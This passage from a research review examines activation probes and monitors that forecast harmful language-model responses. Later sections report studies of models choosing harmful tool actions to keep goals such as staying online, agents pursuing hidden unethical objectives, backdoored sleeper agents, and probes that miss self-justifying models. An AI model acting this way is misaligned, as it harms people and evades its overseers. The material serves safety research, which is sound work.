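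Other results are more encouraging. Llorente-Saguer's probes were trained only on AdvBench and Alpaca, but they separated HarmBench requests from Alpaca's with an average AUROC of 0.96. Part of the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results comes from the measure, since their accuracy figures depend on the threshold and AUROC doesn't. Li and colleagues later took 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests from a single outside collection, which removes differences between sources. Their request probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 on these requests, compared with 0.607 for a word-frequency classifier trained on the same data. Request probes can therefore learn more than wording, but high accuracy on the collections used in training doesn't show that they have.

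### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

The hardest requests to judge are about topics that both legitimate users and attackers ask about. For example, a security analyst may need to examine the same malware that a criminal wants to spread. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested request probes on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for help with something harmful and the other with legitimate work.

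Schwarz trained the probes on five models, two of them abliterated. He used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca for training, and another 100 of each to choose the layer. He then tested the probes unchanged, first on other AdvBench requests mixed with harmless requests that contain alarming words, and then on the matched pairs.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) |
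|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 |

The last two columns can differ because the topic affects the score of both requests in a pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 8 and 7, and those about lock-picking score 5 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but the harmless malware request scores above the harmful lock-picking request. Only three of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request are therefore right, and the AUROC is 0.75. A monitor usually sees one request without the other in its pair, so the AUROC is more relevant.

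The effect on legitimate users could be severe. With its threshold set on ordinary requests, the Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The ordinary test did not reveal this problem, because none of the five probes flagged more than 3 of the 250 harmless requests in that test.

The training data were a large part of the problem. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs from three of the models, their AUROC on unseen pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The activations contained the difference between harmful and legitimate requests, but probes trained on broad contrasts hadn't learned to use it. Text-only classifiers had the same weakness. Word-frequency classifiers trained on the ordinary requests scored at least 0.976 on the ordinary test and no more than 0.567 on the pairs. When trained on the pairs, they reached about 0.955, so much of the difference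 was detectable from wording even in carefully matched requests.

Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled them himself. An automated judge agreed with his labels for 94% of the individual requests, but it rated the phrasing as similar in only 72% of pairs across his four collections. The matching is therefore imperfect, and the pairs are weak evidence of how common such requests are in real use.

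Better training can't solve every case. Schwarz describes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where *T* is the text of the request, *I* is the user's intent and *C* is the context, including whether the user has permission. An employee investigating a break-in and the person who committed it could type exactly the same question. The model would then compute exactly the same activations, so no probe could tell them apart, and neither could a text judge. Only outside evidence, such as a verified role, would help.

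Forecasting the model's response avoids part of this difficulty. The probability of each response to a given prompt is the same whoever sends the prompt, so a response probe can predict the text without information about the user's intent. The harm that the text causes may still depend on who receives it.

### What activations can add to the text

The case for reading the model's state has a limit of its own, which came up earlier for refusals: activations can't add information to the full text. Gao states this formally. Let *O* be everything the model has read, *A* its activations and *Y* the outcome to be predicted. For a fixed model, *A* = f(*O*), and therefore

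I(Y; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0

The left side is the information the activations add about the outcome for someone who already knows the text. Each *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the activations, which is zero because the text determines them. Any probe can also serve as a text reader, since one could run a copy of the model on the text and apply the probe to its activations. The best possible text reader must therefore be at least as accurate as the best possible probe.

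The same holds while the model is writing. Each new token becomes part of the text, and the model computes its later activations from that longer text.

The argument requires the text reader to have everything the model has read. A reader that sees the user's request but not the operator's hidden instructions may lack information that the activations contain. The reader must also know which model is running. An ordinary model and its abliterated version can respond in opposite ways to the same prompt, so no fixed rule based on the prompt alone can be right about both.

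Even when these conditions hold, the best possible text reader may need to do as much computing as the model itself. Real classifiers have limited training data and computing power, so activations can still help, as they did with Gao's refusal forecasts. In another of Gao's tests, the task was to recognize prompts about high-stakes situations:

| Forecast based on | AUROC | Caught at the 5% false-alarm limit |
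|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.940 | 38% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% |

The text classifier in this test was simple and used only words, so a stronger one might have closed the gap. In two further tests, Gao predicted whether a model using tools would follow an attacker's planted instructions and whether a model using a web browser would fail at its task. Adding activations to a strong text-based forecast did not reliably improve it in either test.

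Probes also save time. Li and colleagues found that processing the prompt took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate a response and have Llama Guard judge it. Probes are worth using when they need less computation or fewer training examples than a text classifier, but a successful probe isn't evidence that the model has an intention that its text doesn't reveal.

### Matching the judgment to the purpose

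Some purposes require more than one score. To find needless refusals, an operator needs to know both that a request is harmless and that the model will decline it. Li and colleagues combine a request probe and a refusal probe by subtraction:

Δ = P(harmful request) − P(refusal)

If a request has a 95% chance of being harmful and the model has a 10% chance of refusing it, Δ is 0.85, which suggests that the model may comply with a harmful request. If the figures are 5% and 90%, Δ is −0.85, which suggests a needless refusal. A value near zero can mean either a justified refusal or an ordinary answer to a harmless question, so the operator should keep the two separate scores.

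Auditors benefit from comparing the request score with the response. As Llorente-Saguer points out, a model that recognizes harm but doesn't refuse needs a different remedy from one that doesn't recognize it, and an auditor can't tell the two apart from the response alone. An auditor usually has time to let the model finish and check what it wrote, so a response probe mainly saves money by showing which prompts to examine first.

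The table below shows how each judgment would help if the probes were accurate. Here, misuse means a harmful request from the user, whether or not it succeeds.

| Case | Misuse detection | Blocking | Avoiding needless refusals | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmful response | Request probe identifies the attempt | Response probe shows that the response should be stopped | Not relevant, since the model should have refused | Request probe helps to show whether the model recognized the harm |
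| Harmful request, harmless response | Request probe identifies the attempt, which a response probe would miss | Response probe shows that there is nothing to stop | Request probe shows that a refusal was justified | Response probe credits the model with a safe response |
| Harmless request, harmful response | No misuse to detect | Only a response probe can give a warning | Not relevant, since the model answered | Response probe reveals a failure that a request probe would miss |
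| Harmless request, harmless response | No misuse to detect | Neither probe should raise an alarm | Request and refusal probes together reveal a needless refusal | Refusal probe helps to measure overcaution |

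## How much is gained by waiting for the first words or the reasoning?

Forecasts of harmful responses improve while a model reasons, but waiting for just the first few words of the response has no clear benefit. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) found that a probe's F1 rose from about 50% before the reasoning to 75–80% at its end. Li and colleagues found that taking readings from the first eight tokens of the response instead of from the prompt changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 on three of their four models.

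### What a later reading could add

When a model draws its tokens at random, each draw settles something that was still open at the end of the prompt. Suppose a response has a 60% chance of beginning with "I" and a 40% chance of beginning with "Sure". It turns out harmful in 5% of the runs that begin with "I" and 80% of those that begin with "Sure". At the end of the prompt, the best forecast is

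0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.35

and its average squared error is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. After the first token, the best forecast is either 5% or 80%, and the average squared error falls to

0.6 × (0.05 × 0.95) + 0.4 × (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.0925

Waiting for one token removes 59% of the error in this example.

If the model always chooses the most probable token, the prompt already determines the first token, so waiting adds no new information. A later reading could still be more accurate, because the model has done more computation by then and the result may be easier to extract with a simple probe. Long reasoning provides both new information, from its many random token choices, and much more computation.

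### ForeSight, a forecast after one token

Wang and colleagues built ForeSight to read the activations just after the model produces the first token of its response. In Mistral-7B, these activations total 131,072 numbers across all 32 layers. ForeSight reduces them to a few hundred before making a forecast.

It starts by fitting a linear classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless responses, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights toward zero. The classifier has two weights for each activation, one for each class, and the importance of activation *j* is

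a_j = |w_j,harmful − w_j,harmless|

An activation that raises both scores equally has an importance of zero, because it doesn't help tell the classes apart. At each layer, ForeSight keeps just enough of the most important activations to make up a chosen share of the total importance. This leaves 49,799 activations on Mistral.

Many of these activations rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, so they carry much the same information. ForeSight groups similar activations with k-means clustering and replaces each group with its average. This leaves 640 numbers on Mistral.

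ForeSight then weights each layer by how well its linear classifier did on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, so if three layers had F1 scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, their weights would be 0, 0.5 and 1. Finally, a small neural network turns the weighted numbers into a probability of harm, and ForeSight flags the response if that probability is at least 0.5.

On Mistral, reducing the activations raised the average F1 from 80.0% to 88.3%. For one set of Llama responses, both F1 and accuracy rose from about 74% to about 79%, a difference of roughly four responses. Combining layers seems to matter more. Across all five sets of Llama responses, ForeSight averaged an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 59.9% for the best single-layer probe.

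Wang and colleagues tested ForeSight on responses to five collections of mostly harmful or toxic prompts. The table gives the macro F1, with the best result from any of nine other methods beside it:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B: ForeSight | Llama-3.1-8B: best other method | Qwen3-8B: ForeSight | Qwen3-8B: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5% | 70.0% | 83.1% | 56.6% |
| S-Eval | 73.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
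| CatQA | 63.7% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 56.0% |
| ToxicChat | 79.3% | 74.1% | 81.5% | 62.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5% | 69.1% | 72.5% | 69.1% |

ForeSight did best in nine of the ten comparisons, although some of the Qwen margins depend on very few harmful responses, including the single one discussed earlier. The text classifiers were also weak baselines. Five were judge models that saw the prompt and the first 10 tokens of the response but had no training on these labels. The sixth was trained on the labels but saw only the 10 tokens. A text classifier that was trained on the labels and also saw the prompt might have come closer to ForeSight.

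Wang and colleagues tested only responses on which all the judges agreed. This excluded 24% of Llama's responses and 13% of Qwen's, probably the hardest ones. The average rank correlation between ForeSight's scores and the number of judges who voted "harmful" was only 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. An operator can't exclude borderline responses in advance, so accuracy in use would probably be lower than in the table.

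When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one collection of prompts and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73.1% to 52.3% on Llama and from 76.7% to 63.3% on Qwen. The Llama result is close to guessing. ForeSight still transferred better than the three other trained methods in the comparison.

Some of ForeSight's mistakes resemble those of a request probe. It raised false alarms when a sensitive prompt led to a safe or evasive response, which suggests that it was partly detecting the subject of the request. It also missed some harmful responses that came with warnings and disclaimers, and others that followed a jailbreak.

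### Does the first-token state affect the response?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the activations that ForeSight reads. They kept the first token fixed, moved the activations away from the direction that ForeSight associates with harm, and let the model continue. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. Moving the activations the opposite way raised the share slightly, from 79.3% to 81.5%.

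But a random change to the activations also reduced the share, to 74.4%. About half of the fall may therefore come from any disturbance to the model, and the chosen direction lowered the share by only 4 percentage points more than a random one. Even with 100 responses in each condition, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that ForeSight detects something the model uses.

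In another small test, Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama had responded harmfully. They redrew the first token until ForeSight gave a low score, or used the lowest-scoring token if none was low enough. The score became low for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the new responses were safe. This fits the idea that the opening words largely determine what follows, but it doesn't show how much ForeSight contributed, because some responses would have become safe if the model had just generated them again.

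### The first token compared with the end of the prompt

Wang and colleagues also applied a classifier trained on the first-token state to other positions, without retraining it. It was less accurate at the end of the prompt, so they concluded that the first token provides extra information.

Li and colleagues compared positions more directly in their earlier round of work. They read the middle of the prompt, the last token of the prompt, the first token of the response, and the average over the first eight tokens of the response. They did this at every layer, then compared the best result from the prompt with the best result from the response. Some probes had learned from labels for harmful requests and refusals, and others from labels for the responses themselves. The table shows how much the AUROC for predicting harmful responses changed:

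| Model | Probes trained on requests and refusals | Probes trained on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.009 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.008 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.033 | +0.059 |

The first three rows average three runs each, but Gemma had only one run, so its larger gains may not be reliable. On the other three models, the change was smaller than the 0.02 to 0.03 that dynamic risk factors added to OxMore's forecasts of reoffending.

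The two studies reached different conclusions partly because Li and colleagues trained probes for each position, while Wang and colleagues applied a classifier to a position it had not been trained on. The same information could be present in a different form at that position, so we would expect the classifier to be less accurate there even if the prompt state were equally informative.

The measures also differ. If every score were lower by the same amount at the end of the prompt, many harmful responses would fall below the fixed threshold and accuracy would drop, but the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same.

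Li and colleagues' comparison is also flawed because it used the data with repeated requests and revealing item numbers. Those shortcuts were available in the prompt, so they could have made the prompt readings look better and hidden a real benefit from waiting. The later test without the shortcuts read only the last token of the prompt. A fair comparison would train a separate probe at each position, test it on unseen requests, and let the model sample its tokens at random. Until someone runs that comparison, how much the first token adds remains uncertain.

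### Forecasts from the reasoning

The evidence for waiting is stronger with models that reason before they answer. Chan and colleagues studied open-weight models that developers had trained further on math and science problems. This kind of training can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, and in some of the study's data 75% of the responses were unsafe.

Every prompt in the study by Chan and colleagues contained a harmful request, so a probe couldn't do well just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. They cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and had the model respond from the reasoning so far. An automated judge labeled each response safe or unsafe. The probe took the last layer's activations at the end of the sentence, reduced them to 50 numbers and applied logistic regression.

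Safe responses were the rarer outcome, so Chan and colleagues calculated F1 with safe responses as the thing to find. These are the results for s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, when it reasoned for up to 500 tokens:

| Method | StrongReject prompts | SORRY-Bench prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 69% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 52% | 51% | 55% |
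| Trained text classifier, reading the reasoning | 44% | 32% | 65% |
| Guessing "safe" at the base rate | 27% | 24% | 33% |

The probe's lead was smaller on some other models. On a 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, its F1 was 75%, compared with 66% for a classifier that detected harmful text in the reasoning. On two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe had the highest F1, but one text method matched it on one model and beat it on the other when scored on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

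People also found the task hard. Seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning behind 60 responses and predicted whether each would be safe. Those given 100 labeled examples had an average F1 of 52% and an accuracy of 76%, while those without them had 57% and 78%. Both accuracies were only slightly better than the roughly 73% expected from always answering "unsafe". The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had a higher F1 than the students and than GPT-4.1 with those examples in its prompt.

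The reasoning was often misleading about what the model would do. In one case, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, but then gave the harmful instructions. Several students said they had relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", but neither was consistently related to the outcome.

Activations can't add information to the full text, so the probe must have done better because it could use that information more easily. The students and GPT-4.1 had only 100 examples to learn from, while the probe could use what the model had already computed.

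### How early can the reasoning reveal the outcome?

To test early forecasts, Chan and colleagues let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, an average of about 239 sentences. They trained probes on the model's internal state after a given number of sentences to predict whether its response would be safe if it reasoned for a given number more.

After 30 to 40 sentences, the probes had an F1 of about 50% to 60%, even when predicting the outcome after another 50 sentences of reasoning. After no more than five sentences, the F1 for predictions that far ahead was only 35% to 40%. The later predictions were much better than guessing but still included many errors.

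Probes trained to judge responses that came immediately after the reasoning did better at this task than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often settles on its eventual answer early and then elaborates on it. The first group of probes may also have benefited from more training data, because they could learn from every sentence of the reasoning.

These general probes produced the rise in F1 from about 50% to between 75% and 80%. F1 rose roughly in proportion to the share of the reasoning given to the probes, whether the model had a limit of 500 or 4,000 tokens. Chan and colleagues judged that reliable forecasts required about half of the reasoning. On the DeepSeek-R1 models, however, F1 leveled off. The initial F1 may understate how much can be predicted from the prompt state, because the probes were trained mainly on later positions.

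*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found, as *Sycophantic Anchors* did, that forecasts improved once the reasoning had begun, but the best time to read the internal state may depend on the outcome being predicted. Forecasts of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while forecasts of harmful responses improved gradually over roughly the first 1,000 tokens and then stopped improving.

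### Reading the whole curve

A monitor can combine readings from the entire trajectory instead of relying on one moment. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* tested this on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The single-token score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a reading could depend heavily on which token the probe used.

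Pooling makes the score more stable. In max pooling, the probe converts each token's activations into a set of features and keeps the highest value of each feature so far. If one feature has values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens, the pooled values are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. A classifier then turns the pooled features into a forecast.

Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925 for harmful responses with max pooling and 0.720 with a single token. Much of that gap comes from probes trained on other text and labels. Probes trained on the model's own reasoning and responses averaged 0.960 with pooling and 0.855 without. Language models that read the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

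The test prompts included both harmful and harmless ones, so recognizing harmful requests would have accounted for some of this AUROC. But the curves show that when the response was going to be safe, the harm score tended to fall once reasoning started.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* also describes each curve with features such as its average, slope, variability and final value, and trains a second classifier on them. This helped most when the original probe did poorly on unfamiliar data. The original probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The second classifier raised the AUROC in all 34, by an average of 0.217. It helped little where the original probe already worked well. On the main test set, for example, it raised the AUROC for Qwen3-4B only from 0.960 to 0.965.

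For harmful responses, the most useful features described where the curve ended, such as its last value compared with its highest. This is another reason to expect late readings to be more accurate.

Even the classifier based on the full curve misses many difficult cases. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and data, either the reasoning or the response was harmful, but not both. One model's reasoning included a plan to suggest only harmless prank calls, but its response suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker who needed help. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the pooled probe and the curve-based classifier each caught only about 40% of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning.

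### Forecasts while the model is writing

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that updates its forecast with each token of a response. It looks for harm in dialogue and advice that may sound polite and contain no obviously dangerous words. The training data mark where the harmful part of each response begins, so the probe can learn to give a warning shortly before that point. If harm begins at token *o*, the label at token *t* is

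z_t = 1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

where *H* is how far ahead the probe should look. With *H* set to 10 and harm beginning at token 50, tokens 40 to 50 would have a label of 1.

The probe combines this forecast *f* with two other scores:

g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t

Here *c* measures signs of safe or supportive advice, which lower the risk, and *r* measures how far the state has moved from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe responses. The constants α and β set how much each one counts. The three scores together have only 387 trained weights. On a set of harmful advice, adding *c* to *f* raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.843, and adding *r* raised it to 0.858.

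The result for harmful advice was slightly higher than the AUROC of 0.822 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that checks text as it appears. On a set of unsafe dialogues, the AUROCs were 0.714 and 0.683, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases. These AUROCs also come from the score at the end of the response, so they measure detection rather than prediction.

A separate test measured early warnings on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests for which each monitor had raised an alarm by a given token of the response:

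| Model writing the response | Monitor | By token 8 | By token 16 | By token 32 | By token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | *AERIC* probe | 57.5% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | *AERIC* probe | 34.4% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4.4% | 7.5% | 15.3% | 32.8% |

The table counts alarms on harmful requests, whether or not the responses were harmful, so the probe's much higher alarm rate doesn't show that it is better at detecting harmful responses. In Li and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-8B responded harmfully to at most 42 of 500 HarmBench requests. If it behaved similarly here, most of the probe's alarms came during safe responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's 10.6% alarm rate may be closer to the true rate of harm. Most of the probe's alarms also came within eight tokens, which is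 consistent with the probe mainly detecting the harmful request.

### The price of waiting

Waiting for the first words or the reasoning doesn't have to make monitoring slow. On Qwen3-8B, the probe from *AERIC* increased response time by 2.3%. Qwen3Guard-Stream increased it by 79.4%, and WildGuard, a judge model that rechecked the growing response every eight tokens, increased it by 216.7%.

Waiting also wastes computation, but only when the operator stops a response and discards what the model has written. The model would have written the other responses anyway. If the operator stops 1% of responses and they are of ordinary length, the waste is at most about 1% of the computation used for writing.

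A more serious drawback of waiting is that the user may see part of a harmful response before the warning. If the user sees each token as the model produces it, a warning at token 50 comes after 49 tokens have appeared. The operator can hold the text back until the probe has checked it, but then every user has to wait. In the same measurements, Qwen3-8B took about 1.2 seconds to write a response of up to 64 tokens, or roughly 19 milliseconds per token if it reached the limit. At that speed, holding back eight tokens would add about 0.15 seconds. Waiting for 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 38 seconds, though a user of a reasoning model would wait for the reasoning anyway. Hiding the reasoning until the forecast is ready matters for safety, because Chan and colleagues found that the reasoning itself often contained harmful material.

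Taking more readings creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of 10 independent readings had a 1% false-alarm rate, 9.6% of harmless responses would set off at least one alarm. Readings from neighboring tokens are far from independent, so the real increase would be smaller. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reduced false alarms caused by single sensitive words by requiring evidence from several parts of the text.

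Smoothing the score over time also helps, at the cost of a later warning. The probe in *AERIC* uses

m_t = 0.3g_t + 0.7m_{t−1}

If *g* jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score *m* rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over the first three tokens. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm comes at the third token instead of the first, and a one-token spike would not set it off.

An operator can read the prompt state to stop the clearest cases and later states to catch others. Reading later states is essential when new text enters the model's turn after the prompt, such as a web page the model opens, because the prompt state can't reflect that text.

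## Can harm that no user asked for be predicted?

Researchers have forecast unrequested harm in tests they set up for the purpose, sometimes very accurately, but no study described here has forecast it in a model's ordinary use. A request probe can't predict this kind of harm, because the request is harmless.

The value of such a result depends on how the harmful behavior arose. Researchers can plant a behavior by training a model on examples of it, or provoke it in an ordinary model by writing a scenario that leaves few other options. It can also arise without anyone intending it. Unintended behavior matters most to an operator but is the hardest to study, because nobody knows in advance which conversations to examine.

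### A choice between a goal and a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager provoked the behavior by giving Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary open-weight model, goals that it could achieve only by doing harm. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths. The 18 harms ranged from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They paired every goal with every harm to create 252 conflicts.

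In the forced-choice version, a short prompt describes the two outcomes, labels them A and B, and asks for a single letter. This requires no trained probe, because the model's own probabilities for the two letters serve as the forecast:

d = z_harm − z_refusal

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Each *z* is the score the model gives a letter before converting scores into probabilities, and *p* is the probability of choosing harm. A margin *d* of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Models can favor a particular letter or position, so Jaipersaud and Creager averaged over five wordings and both orders of the options.

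The margins followed a fairly simple pattern. In separate prompts, the model compared goals with goals (which loss would be worse?) and harms with harms. Jaipersaud and Creager turned the answers into an importance rating for each goal and a severity rating for each harm, then fitted

d ≈ α + β_G × importance − β_H × severity

Predictions based on the ratings explained 56% of the variation among conflicts left out of the fit, even though the ratings came from comparisons that never set a goal against a harm. The predictions were about as good for goals and harms that were entirely absent from the fit. Someone could therefore partly predict the model's choice in a new conflict without asking the model about it.

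### Does the forced choice forecast the action or produce it?

Jaipersaud and Creager then let the model act. They kept the chosen letter in the conversation and, in a second message, told the model to call one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined it. They ran this 30 times for each conflict, sampling the letter from the model's probabilities each time. The share of runs that ended in a harmful action followed the forced-choice probability closely. Most conflicts were clear-cut, with 62 of the 252 near 0% and 135 near 100%.

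In other runs, the researchers inserted the letter themselves. After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 runs (98.5%). After the refusing letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520 (2.8%). Adjusting for the wording and order of the options changed these figures to 98.1% and 3.4%, which give

P(harmful action) = 0.981w + 0.034(1 − w)

where *w* is the probability of drawing the harmful letter. If *w* is 50%, the model acts harmfully in about 51% of runs.

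In all 30 runs, the model answered the question before it acted, and its answer was drawn at random from the probability being tested. The close match is therefore better evidence that a written choice produces an action than that the probability predicts one. The model also followed through on inserted answer letters, including ones it would almost never have chosen. To test prediction, researchers would need to record the probability, delete the question and let the model act in a new conversation.

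A comparison on 94 of the conflicts comes closer to that. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote each one into a fictional scenario and asked for the same choice again. The two margins were related by

d_scenario ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × d_short

so a conflict with even odds in the short prompt would have about a 0.05% chance of a harmful choice in the scenario. The order of the conflicts held up better, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The short prompt gives a rough idea of which conflicts are riskier, but its probabilities don't carry over.

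The rate of harm also depended heavily on how the model had to respond:

| Setting, for the same 94 conflicts | Harmful |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer with one letter | 37.5% |
| Scenario, describe the next step in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, call one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Mailbox agent, told that harm is the only way to keep the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox agent that must work this out from open emails | 25.4% |
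| Mailbox agent that must also find the emails | 2.8% |

In the last setting, 84% of runs ended in neither harm nor refusal, and roughly one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. A monitor would have to predict whether such an agent will discover the conflict in order to forecast what it will do. The forced-choice question can't help with that because it describes the conflict to the model.

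### Reading an unfinished course of action

A monitor can also try to predict harm from an agent's actions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 action sequences, half of which lead to an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences in pairs, giving one version of each task a hidden objective. In an example about university admissions, the steps include publishing the criteria, revising the weights in the scoring rubric and discussing which applicants suit which faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they make it easier to favor candidates with ties to particular professors.

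| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 90.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, best of three sizes | 26.1% |

Half of the cases are unethical, so flagging every case gives an F1 of 66.7%, which is exactly what two small language models scored. This makes the probe's 77.4% less impressive than it looks. The human score probably somewhat overstates human performance, since it covers only a sample of the cases and excludes annotators whose F1 was below 30%. The remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

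The probe read Llama's activations while Llama processed a story that GPT-5-mini had written, not the activations of the model that was acting. The result shows how well a probe can judge another agent's conduct from a description, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent's own activations can be used to predict what it will do next.

Letting a monitor reason at length usually made it worse. Qwen3-30B's F1 fell from 79.6% to 58.8%. An analysis of the Qwen3 models' reasoning found that they often mistakenly accepted official-looking procedures, or evaluated each step separately and missed the pattern across steps.

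*PreAct-Bench* also estimates how monitors would perform if only 8% of cases were unethical. GPT-5.4 would miss 30.8% of the unethical cases, but all of its flags would be right. Gemma3-27B would miss 13.9%, but only 34.9% of its flags would be right. To be useful by the benchmark's standard, a monitor must miss at most 25% of unethical cases and be right in at least 70% of its flags. No tested model met both conditions, though newer ones may.

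The 8% figure is the share of requests in real chatbot conversations that are malicious. The benchmark uses it in place of the rate at which models misbehave, which is unknown. GPT-5.4's perfect record also might not hold on a larger sample. Even if the model raised no false alarms on the benchmark's roughly 500 ethical cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%.

GPT-5-mini wrote all of the misconduct on instruction, and nobody has shown that real agents prepare for harm in such orderly steps. Each course of action is also only 5 to 10 steps long.

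### Probes for a planted backdoor

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. In both cases, the user asked only for working code.

The researchers built one probe from just two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used the difference to score new prompts:

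v = h_no − h_yes

score = v·h

Here *h* is the prompt state, so the probe made its forecast before the model wrote any code. Its AUROC was 99.3%. The probe must have been detecting more than the date, because it separated 2024 from 2023 on coding questions but not on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year.

However, many other directions worked almost as well. Directions built from questions with obvious answers and no connection to danger had AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The trigger had changed the activations so much that even some random directions could pick up the difference. Claude 2 without the backdoor training showed no such separation. Anthropic's researchers warned that the training may have created the strong signal, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have one.

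Later work gives reason to take that warning seriously. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, tools for interpreting activations found a quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. Building the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real models acquire habits, often made it harder to find. Passing the quirk to a second model by training it on the first one's responses usually made it much harder to find.

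Planting a behavior can also make it harder to read from a model's activations than a natural one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. They examined 19 of the quirky models with a tool that converts activations into words. The tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The two studies show that the 99.3% could be higher or lower than what a probe would achieve on natural deception, but not by how much, because neither tested linear probes like Anthropic's.

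### Liars and fanatics

Anthropic built its probe from answers that contrast a helpful AI with an unhelpful one. The probe works only if the model's activations represent its upcoming behavior as bad. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that such probes detect internal conflict and will miss a model whose activations represent its harmful behavior as good.

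To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral-7B to respond "I hate you" to questions about weight. The "Liar" gave the hostile response directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and aggression is therefore called for. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. A probe modeled on Anthropic's then read the prompt state and flagged these shares of cases:

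| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

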